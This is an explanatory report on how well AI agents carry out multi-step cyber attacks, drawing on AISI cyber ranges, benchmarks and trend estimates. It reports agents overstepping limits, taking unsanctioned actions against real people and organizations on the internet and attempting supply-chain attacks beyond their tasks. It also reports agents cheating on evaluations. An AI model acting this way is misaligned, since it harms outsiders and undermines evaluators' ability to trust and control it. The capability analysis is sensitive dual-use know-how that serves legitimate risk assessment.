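OpenHands got in on every run, but its connection was unstable and broke eight times in total. Each time, it used the same exploit to get back in and resumed exploring. A skilled human would have set up a more reliable connection first, but OpenHands never did. On a monitored network, each new break-in would have given the defenders another chance to notice the attack. OpenHands also scanned only one internal subnet, which limited the number of machines it could find to attack next.

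Tung and colleagues attribute the agents' failures to poor judgement about when to test an exploit, how widely to look, and when to prepare for foreseeable problems. They rule out forgetfulness because both agents kept track of what they had learned during reconnaissance.

Their comparison with human experts is informal, since no human attacked the network under the same conditions for this test and the authors relied on their own experience of what a skilled tester would do. They were also about to present their own system for addressing these weaknesses. The agents' instructions banned password guessing, which real attackers use, and infrastructure problems ended the runs. It is also puzzling that the paper faults Cochise for rejecting an exploit that might have worked, because it describes the flaws Cochise identified as not exploitable on the target. The account of OpenHands is more convincing,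 because the same failure occurred eight times and the remedy is standard practice.

### Whether stronger models make the same mistakes

The acting models in both studies date from late 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since completed longer attacks on AISI's ranges. But a better model removes some weaknesses faster than others. Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.1 in each of their three systems. In PentestAgent, the share of failed runs with repeated mistakes fell from 76% to 39%. In PentestGPT, where a human types in the commands that the model proposes, it rose from 52% to 82%, even though the system succeeded more often. The newer model may have solved the easier tasks, leaving harder ones among the failures. In EnIGMA, the share fell from 85% to 65%, but the system completed no more tasks.

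*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of PentestGPT on three practice machines. The older version, running the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, stalled in all three attempts on the two harder machines. Each time, it had already found information that pointed to a way forward. On one machine, the password was the name of a file, but the agent tried the file's contents and then spent about ten rounds guessing logins. The newer version, running Claude Opus 4.8, completed all three machines in every run the researchers counted. The scaffold also changed between versions, and solutions to these machines are public, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from better planning.

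The researchers then gave the newer version a longer target and a stronger model, Claude Opus 5. The agent used all 60 of its allowed decisions in each of the three runs without gaining a foothold. This time no two of its tasks had the same objective, but it kept investigating ever narrower questions about the same two exposed services. In two of the three runs, the final record contains no attempt to exploit anything.

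## Completing long attack chains: results from cyber ranges

An agent has many chances to get stuck in a long attack, so it may seldom finish even if it rarely goes wrong. By the earlier calculation, an agent that gets each of 32 steps right 95% of the time completes the attack only 19% of the time. At 80% per step, it completes the attack less than once in a thousand attempts.

Retries help a lot if the agent notices when a step has failed. Suppose each try has an 80% chance of success and the agent may try each of the 32 steps three times. If it notices every failure, it fails a step only when all three tries fail, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. It then completes the attack with probability 0.992³², or about 77%. Suppose instead that it notices each failure only 70% of the time and otherwise carries on as though the step had worked. Each try then has a 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 chance of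 failing in a way the agent notices, so the agent's chance of getting through a step is 0.8 × (1 + 0.14 + 0.14²), or about 93%. Over 32 steps, its chance of completing the attack is about 9%. Both agents are equally likely to succeed on any one try, but the one that notices all its failures completes the attack more than eight times as often.

The calculation assumes that tries are independent, that all steps are equally hard, and that an unnoticed failure ends the attack. Real attacks break all three assumptions, sometimes to the agent's advantage. A second try based on the same mistaken belief as the first will usually fail too. Lohrasbi and colleagues' agents often retried this way, and an agent that does so is only slightly more likely to succeed with three tries than with one.

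On the other hand, steps within a run tend to succeed or fail together, because an agent that has understood a network will do well at most of them. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of success per step in half of its runs and 91% in the other half. The average is still 95%, but the agent now completes 39% of its attacks instead of 19%, nearly all of them in the better runs. An agent can also discover late that an early step failed and go back, or reach the same machine by another route. So the formula shows why noticing failures matters, but predicting how often a particular agent will finish requires running it through a whole attack many times.

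### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built two ranges for this purpose. The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a corporate network, runs from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Cooling Tower has only seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and the newest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. The best single run by any model reached 22 steps.

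Those 22 steps would have taken a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours that the paper estimates for the whole attack. The ten remaining steps were less than a third of the total but more than half of the work, averaging about 48 minutes each, compared with 16 for the completed ones. Counting completed steps therefore makes an unfinished attack look closer to success than it was. The estimates of human time are rough, and in April 2026 AISI estimated 20 hours for the same attack.

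In that April report, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, so its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. If every step had been equally hard, a typical failed run by an agent with a 30% completion rate would have ended after about 12 steps. Mythos Preview's failed runs went further, which suggests that a few hard steps late in the attack stopped it.

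OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came next. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI first reported 2 full completions in 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later gave the figure as 3 in 10, and also reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview:

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Not completed |
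| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score this closely. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true completion rate of 45% on The Last Ones, which is the average of their results, a gap of three or more completions would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that range before.

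Cooling Tower also shows that the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty. The newest models in the earlier paper averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and none got past the third. Taken at face value, the newer Mythos Preview's completion rates imply a success rate per step of about 98% on The Last Ones and 84% on Cooling Tower. The designers of each range decide what counts as a step, and Cooling Tower's steps are evidently bigger than those in The Last Ones. The industrial equipment is not necessarily what makes them harder. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office IT, so its failure doesn't show how it would have handled the equipment.

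### What a larger token budget buys

The same agent can score low or high depending on how long testers let it run. In the earlier paper, the number of completed steps rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase in tokens added a similar number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and an attacker can get this improvement by spending more money, without any extra skill.

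But the number of tokens needed rises quickly. Opus 4.6 went from averaging 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens to about 16 at 100 million. If each further tenfold increase had added another six steps, it would have needed several hundred times more tokens, or tens of billions, to average all 32. The newer Mythos Preview completed the attack within 100 million tokens in most of its runs. An attacker who wants to finish a long attack gains far more from a better model than from spending more tokens on an old one.

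More tokens also stop helping at some point. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* finds that three of the five models it examines on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, which the paper defines as gaining less than one percentage point, or about a third of a step, per tenfold increase in tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had levelled off at a low level, and the newer Mythos Preview at a high average but short of full completion. Mythos Preview's unfinished runs had apparently got stuck, and more time would probably not have helped. AISI's April report found Mythos Preview still improving at the same limit, but it tested the first version of the model.

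The effect of a budget cap is clearest on shorter tasks. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its isolated hacking problems to compare results over time. It estimates that six of these problems would take a human expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt under the cap, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. A reader who saw only the capped scores would have concluded that the model couldn't solve the sixth problem.

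Newer models tend to gain more from large token budgets. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* finds that newer models solved more tasks, solved them more consistently across attempts, and used fewer tokens. The gains in consistency and in the number of tasks solved were largest on the harder tasks. Consistency matters most for long attacks, because a small rise in the success rate of each step compounds over the chain. All ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens per task, so a test with a fixed, modest budget understates what a well-funded attacker could do, probably by more with each generation of models.

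The tests were easier than real attacks in one respect, because the testers told each agent whether it had completed the task. An agent that wrongly believed it had finished could therefore carry on. A real victim usually won't provide this feedback.

### Zero Energy

By mid-2026 both ranges had become too easy to show differences between the best models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder successor. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike in The Last Ones, the designers planted no route for the attacker to find. They tried to secure the network properly, so an agent had to discover weaknesses they did not know about.

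AISI built the range with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest account of the technical report. The range's Windows machines and accounts are split into three separate groups, for corporate work, management and research, so control of one does not give control of the others. Administrators work from a dedicated machine. The network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and the computers run automated protection software.

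The agent started on its own machine, which was connected to the network, but it had no login for the network. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research group's Windows systems, and it had to prove this by recovering the main administrator account's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. AISI gave the agent only this goal, without a list of subtasks or a map of the network.

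AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed the attack | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The median time and cost both fell by more than 60% between one model and its successor.

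GPT-6 Astra completed the attack in all twelve attempts, which rules out a low success rate, though it may still fail sometimes. An agent that succeeded only 78% of the time would complete twelve in a row about once in twenty tries. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never completed the attack, and that difference is far too large to be luck. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol had scored almost as well as GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's isolated network-attack tasks, so a small gap on single tasks can accompany a large gap on a full attack.

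According to AISI's technical report, the models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test them, combining what they learned on different systems, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It is close to what Lohrasbi and colleagues meant by adaptation. Their agents, built on models about a year older, hardly ever adapted in the harder of their two scenarios.

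The agents probably still made mistakes. The fastest run took about a third of the median time, so a typical run must have spent many hours on slower approaches or dead ends. On this network, a dead end used up only time and tokens. A completion rate of 100% therefore shows that the agents recovered from their errors, but not how many they made.

The range took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. Some news coverage contrasted the five months with the five hours of the fastest run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time needed to build a test with the time needed to pass it. The relevant comparison would be with a team of skilled humans attacking the same network.

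AISI believes the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating. OpenAI's own evidence for that rating was about flaws and exploits, while Zero Energy tests the other criterion, a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. The strength of that support depends on how hardened the target really was.

### How much easier Zero Energy was than a real company

The most awkward problem is that a router in the range was misconfigured. AISI meant the agents to start outside the company and break in through its externally visible machines, but the router let them disguise their connections as coming from inside and reach protected internal services and domain controllers directly. They still had no passwords. AISI describes the result as a position of assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold.

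So the test provides little evidence about breaking in from outside, but good evidence about what an agent can do once inside. The mistake also makes Zero Energy more comparable with AISI's older ranges, which gave the attacker initial access too. The head start was not enough by itself, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably also had it and failed every time. The next version of the range will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it.

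AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make them refuse or limit such help. A criminal with an ordinary account would therefore not get the same performance. That difference is very important when judging the immediate risk from the public version of the model, but it has little bearing on whether the model is competent enough to carry out the attack.

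The network had automated protection that could block an action, but no human or AI investigated alerts, closed accounts or disconnected machines. An agent that needs 15 hours of experiments would have plenty of time to be noticed on a monitored network, so its success rate there could be much lower. Zero Energy provides no basis for estimating how much lower.

The range's technical defences also had gaps. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates stored logins from the rest of the system, was off because it did not work well on the range's nested virtual machines. The systems also lacked the security updates released since September. Stealing credentials was among the most resource-intensive steps for Lohrasbi and colleagues' agents, so the absence of Credential Guard may have made the attack considerably easier, depending on the routes the agents took.

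Zero Energy's size and design could make it easier or harder to attack than a real company's network. It is small and has no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies accumulate. Zorz quotes AISI as calling a fully on-premises network "unusual today". An attacker at Marlow Freight would have more machines to search, but could also try to trick a dispatcher or look for a server that nobody has updated since 2019. Zero Energy offers neither option, which probably makes it harder in that respect than many real companies.

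The test put the models at a disadvantage by denying them internet access, and AISI thinks better scaffolds, bigger budgets or human steering could all improve the results. Thesis9 reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. That description seems fair for GPT-5.6 Sol, given how much budgets affected earlier scores. For the Astra models, the results are a floor only for networks like this one. Their success rate here cannot rise above 100%, and it could easily be lower on a defended network.

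The Astra models don't complete every long attack either. A single range, however realistic, tests only one combination of obstacles. Despite its 11 completions out of 11, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. On Irregular's problems that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, it solved 39% of the hard ones and none of the hardest group.

### Attack depth and network size in RangeBench

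To measure how success changes as an attack gets longer or a network gets bigger, testers need many ranges that differ in one respect at a time. *RangeFactory* provides a collection of 1,148 small networks called RangeBench. AI agents built them by combining software that has publicly known flaws into chains of three machines, in which the attacker can reach the second only through the first and the third only through the second. Each of the 287 different chains appears in networks of four sizes.

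Four models each attempted every range once: the Chinese models Kimi-K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. In the main comparison, the agents received a list of the target services, their flaws and the necessary passwords. The last column below gives a calculated rate of completing the chain, which assumes that each model breaches every machine independently and as often as it breached the first.

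| Model | Breached the first machine | Breached all three | All three, among runs that breached the first | All three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 75.5% | 40.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 65.6% | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 53.0% | 8.7% |

Between a quarter and nearly half of the runs that gained a foothold failed to complete the attack, which *RangeFactory* rightly treats as evidence of a gap between getting in and finishing. But success fell much more slowly than the simple formula predicts. GPT-5.6-Luna completed the chain almost three times as often as it would have if success on each machine were independent.

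One would expect this if success at one step makes success at the next more likely. In runs that breach the first machine, the agent is more likely to have working tools and to have understood its instructions. These runs also exclude most refusals, which the researchers counted as failures and which would tend to occur at the start. Kimi-K3 breached the second machine in 87% of the runs that had breached the first, and the third in 87% of the runs that had breached the second. The first machine was the biggest obstacle for all four models. AISI's ranges mostly skip that stage, so they may leave out the point where many attacks by weaker models would end.

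The agents completed fewer chains when they had to find the targets themselves. Given only the entry address and the goal, Kimi-K3 completed 15.4% of the chains and GPT-5.6-Luna 4.5%. In further runs, Kimi-K3 was less likely to breach any machine without the list, and its chance of completing the chain after a breach fell even more. With the full list, it breached at least one machine in about 74% of its runs and completed the chain in three quarters of those. Without the list or a map, it breached at least one machine in 46% of its runs and completed the chain in a third of those.

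So missing information hurt Kimi-K3 more after the foothold than before it. At the start, the agent has one address to examine. Once inside, it has to work out which machines exist, which one leads further into the network, and how to attack it from its new position. The list removes most of that work. It also names known flaws, which the model may remember from its training data, so part of the benefit could come from recognizing them rather than from easier planning.

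Attacks on larger networks succeeded less often and took much longer. Kimi-K3's completion rate fell from 60.8% on networks with about 7 visible machines to 50.2% on networks with about 50, and GPT-5.6-Luna's fell from 29.0% to 19.2%. Both rates dropped by about 10 percentage points, but GPT-5.6-Luna, the weaker model, lost a third of its successes, while Kimi-K3 lost about a sixth. A typical run also took 51 to 74% more tool calls and 71 to 84% more time on the larger networks.

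These figures may exaggerate the effect of network size, because every run had a one-hour limit. In the largest networks, the median run took 60 minutes for GLM-5.2 and nearly 64 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so about half of their runs must have reached the limit. Some of those agents might have finished with more time. A patient attacker has no such limit, although a longer search gives a security team more time to react.

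RangeBench is also far simpler than Zero Energy. Its chains are short and contain only known flaws, and the researchers kept a range only if an AI agent with instructions for each exploit had completed it. This guarantees that every range is solvable, but it probably excludes some of the harder ones, since a stronger model completed 12 of the 150 rejected ranges it was given. None of the four models is as capable as the Astra models, so the percentages are better evidence of how depth, size and information affect an agent than of what the best agents can do.

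### When agents break the rules of a test

A range score is meaningful only if the agent reached the goal in a way that resembles an attack on a real network, and agents sometimes reach it in other ways. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times using several models, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations.

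Those agents were supposed to attack a simulated target. Agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests had likewise compromised another company's systems. It isn't clear that the newest models have stopped doing this. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI praised GPT-6 Astra for respecting the boundaries of its tasks, but that independent tests found it exceeded them.

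The harm to outsiders is the more serious problem, but such behaviour also makes scores hard to interpret. Suppose an agent obtains the flag in 60 of 100 runs, but breaks the rules to get it in 8 of those 60. A program that checks only the flag gives it 60%. A tester who counts the 8 as failures gives it 52%, and one who discards them gives it 57%. None of these scores is obviously right, because the 8 runs don't show whether the agent could have solved the problem as intended.

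Shortcuts distort measurements of long attacks even more. An agent that reaches the goal by bypassing 20 of 32 steps hasn't shown that it can sustain a long chain. Measurements can also understate an agent's ability, as when Yu and colleagues rejected successes that relied on a flaw other than the assigned one.

What the shortcut exploited therefore matters. If the agent finds an unplanned weakness in the simulated company's network, it has done what a good attacker does, which was the aim in Zero Energy, but if it breaks the software that runs or grades the test, it has found a weakness that no victim would have. Zero Energy's misconfigured router falls in between, because AISI never intended the opening but real companies often misconfigure routers.

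Testers can prevent some rule-breaking by cutting off the internet, as AISI did for Zero Energy. This protects outsiders and stops the agent from looking up answers, but it also removes documentation and tools that a real attacker could download, so the score may be too low. Inside the range, testers can tell a clever attack from a broken test only by reading the logs, and a typical successful run on Zero Energy produced 15 to 43 hours of them.

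## How fast agents improve and how soon open models follow

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, completed every uninterrupted run. Astra is clearly more capable, but a range that one model always fails and the next always completes cannot show by how much. Measuring the rate of improvement requires many tasks of graded difficulty and a scale that works for both old and new models, usually the time a human expert would need for each task.

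### The time-horizon method

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, applied the method to software work in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Researchers assemble tasks of very different lengths and time skilled people on them. They then run a model on every task and fit a logistic curve, which slopes down from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. One way to write the curve is:

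p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

A hypothetical agent with h = 160 minutes and b = 1 succeeds at half of the tasks that take an expert 160 minutes, 80% of 40-minute tasks and 20% of tasks that take almost 11 hours. Its 80% horizon is therefore 40 minutes, and its 99% horizon is about a minute and a half. An attack with dozens of dependent steps needs reliability much closer to 99% than to 50% at each step, so an agent with a long 50% horizon may still rarely complete one.

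The last step is to plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve. If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/D) in m months. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on its hacking tasks. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model one year further along the trend would reach 16 × 2^(12/4.7), or about 94 minutes. With a doubling time of 8 months, it would reach about 45 minutes. After two years, the faster trend gives about nine hours and the slower one about two.

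### Estimates of the doubling time

AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* repeated that figure in December. By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when "reasoning" models appeared. These models work through a problem in text before answering.

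Other researchers have found similar rates. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks that take an expert from half a second to 25 hours, and found a doubling time of about 5 months. A larger study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, with ten professional security experts found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results since late 2024.

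The last column below shows what a 16-minute horizon would become after a year at each rate.

| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Doubling time | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019–2025 | Software | 50% | 7 months | 53 minutes |
| METR's results since late 2024, fitted by AISI | Software | 80% | 4.2 months | 116 minutes |
| Peters, July 2025 | Hacking | 50% | 5 months | 84 minutes |
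| Lyptus, since 2019 | Hacking | 50% | 9.8 months | 37 minutes |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | Hacking | 50% | 5.7 months | 69 minutes |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 45 minutes |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 80% | 4.7 months | 94 minutes |

Estimates of the doubling time that focus on recent models mostly fall between four and six months. The horizons themselves are much harder to compare across studies. Peters found a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. Lyptus, which used different tasks and test conditions, found one of about three hours for the best models of February 2026. If both figures belonged on one scale, the horizon would have doubled about every seven weeks, a rate that none of the studies found.

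None of these figures measures operational competence directly. AISI's tasks are self-contained problems, such as taking a program apart to find its weakness. AISI left its cyber ranges out of the calculation because it had only two at the time. The doubling time therefore measures how quickly individual skills improve.

### Sources of error

AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. If all the guesses were too high by the same factor, every horizon would be too long but the doubling time would be unaffected. An error that grew with task length would distort the doubling time too. For example, if AISI got the short tasks right but rated the long ones at twice their true length, five apparent doublings in 23.5 months (one every 4.7 months) would really be four (one every 5.9 months). AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more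 and few human timings for them, so an error like this could easily go unnoticed.

The small number of models is a lesser problem. When AISI recalculated the trend leaving out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

A more serious difficulty is that the best models now solve nearly all of the tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Estimating a model's time horizon requires tasks long enough that its success rate drops, but AISI's longest task takes 12 hours. Both models were clearly above the 8-month and 4.7-month trends, but the upper limits on their horizons are very uncertain. Cheating may also distort the estimates, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

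AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task keeps its horizons measurable but also lowers them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure must be partly extrapolated, because it exceeds the longest task AISI had described in May.

It also found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a human would take. Giving these models 20 times as many tokens lengthened the horizon only sevenfold, when it should have grown about 20-fold if tokens were the only limit. The models probably also lacked skill or reliability on the longest tasks.

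AISI explains that many older models soon stopped improving with a bigger token budget because they struggled to track the state of a task, recover from failures and plan far ahead, so extra tokens mostly added cost. Lohrasbi and colleagues found the same weaknesses in their attack logs. As newer models overcome them, they can make use of larger budgets, so measured progress is faster when the budget is larger. For models released in the preceding year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the same ratio held for the 4.7-month estimate, the doubling time would be about three months.

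But newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. An attack that depends on one of those tasks could fail with the newer model, even though that model scores higher on average.

### Whether Mythos broke the trend

AISI said in May 2026 that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tried to measure the jump with other data, combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index and fitting a straight line to the scores since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April was about seven months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). An earlier version of Mythos Preview had scored much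 like GPT-5.5, which explains why some commentators saw no difference between the two.

Most of the benchmarks test whether agents can write exploits for known flaws. Irregular's CyScenarioBench goes further and counts only runs that complete an attack from end to end. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs, compared with 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and none for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. So agents have improved at complete attacks as well as single exploits.

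Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organizations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This rise may reflect heavier spending rather than greater ability. Anthropic had just offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model to search their own software, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. On curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

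Epoch AI thinks the model is better at this work mostly because it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. It can do this partly because it can build an exploit to check whether a suspected flaw is real. Such checks are valuable to an attacking agent because a working exploit is much better evidence than the agent's opinion of its own work.

Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. He told a US congressional subcommittee in June that the new models "do not represent an unexpected jump in capability". In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) cites a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would reach 87% in early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos scored 93% in April. He also lists AI systems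 that had been finding unknown flaws in real software since 2024.

This is weak evidence against a jump in hacking ability. SWE-bench tests programming, and its scores cannot rise above 100%, so even an enormous improvement would look modest. The figures also fit a jump quite well, since the best models went from seven points below the forecast to six points above it within a few months. Meserole's list of discovered flaws is more persuasive, but Epoch AI did not find a clear jump in that ability either. His testimony contains little evidence against the jump Epoch AI did find, which was in exploits.

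The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between the two in *Claude Mythos #3*. He argues that Mythos is roughly what one would expect from a larger model given the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to make models larger was itself a break from the trend.

Some of the disagreement comes from what people count. Small gains in reliability at each step compound over a long attack, so steady progress on single steps can produce a sudden rise in completed attacks. Defenders have good reason to care about completed attacks, and the rise can surprise them even if every underlying trend is smooth.

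### Progress since the summer

Results from later models make an isolated jump less likely. AISI had published no newer doubling time by late October 2026, but other tests show large gains. ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, consists of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In July, the strongest American models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their own choosing, on an average of 20 flaws. In the autumn, OpenAI reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra.

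OpenAI was concerned that some of these flaws might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer output tokens. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attack.

Exploits are only part of an attack, but results from Irregular's multi-stage scenarios and Zero Energy also suggest that agents are improving quickly. AISI described the Zero Energy results as evidence of a "rapid advance" since April. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used stronger words in the title of its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Neither gives a new rate of improvement, and estimating one reliably would require a large set of tasks that take experts days or weeks.

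### How far open-weight models are behind

The leading models in these trends are all closed, so users can reach them only through the developer or its partners. An attacker who wants a model that nobody can take away has to use an open-weight one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measures how long open models take to catch up by comparing each one's release date with that of the closed model it matches.

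| Open-weight model | Closest match on 70 single tasks | Lag | Result on The Last Ones | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI puts the lag of open models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for the open models of early and mid-2025. Lyptus found a similar lag of 5.7 months for an older open model, GLM-5, according to the summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*.

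Both models in the table were further behind on the long attack than on single tasks, as one would expect if operational competence is harder to reproduce than individual skills. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalled because one step was too difficult or because the model could not sustain the plan.

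The next strong open model narrowed the gap on long attacks. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran the model on The Last Ones ten times (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 completed the attack once and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

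How far behind Kimi K3 is depends on the measure. It completed the range only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But its average was close to that of Opus 4.6, which was five months old, and on ExploitBench it failed to run its own code on any of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 thus carried out a whole network attack with little ability to write advanced exploits. An attacker evidently doesn't need such exploits on a network with a planted route and no defenders.

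The gap in ability between open and closed models also depends on how fast the leaders are improving, so it can widen even while the lag in months shrinks. If the leaders' horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means that the best closed model has a horizon 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open model's. If it doubles every three months, the same lag means a horizon 2.5 to 5 times as long.

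If the lag of four to seven months held, open models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. They would match GPT-6 Astra, which AISI was already testing in September, in the first months of 2027. AISI warns against such extrapolation because its results do not show whether open models will repeat the big jumps of April. They might do so through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Meserole, who speaks for the companies whose models others copy, told Congress that distillation passes on a model's abilities without its safeguards. His concern is still reasonable, since distillation could let a developer catch up faster than its own research would allow.

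### What an attempt costs

In AISI's price comparison, a run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so an attacker who rents computers elsewhere might pay more or less.

For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could start about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but the extra runs would add little if all 70 stalled at the same step. A fairer comparison uses single tasks that both models solved every time, and on that basis the open models are cheaper for work they can do reliably. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

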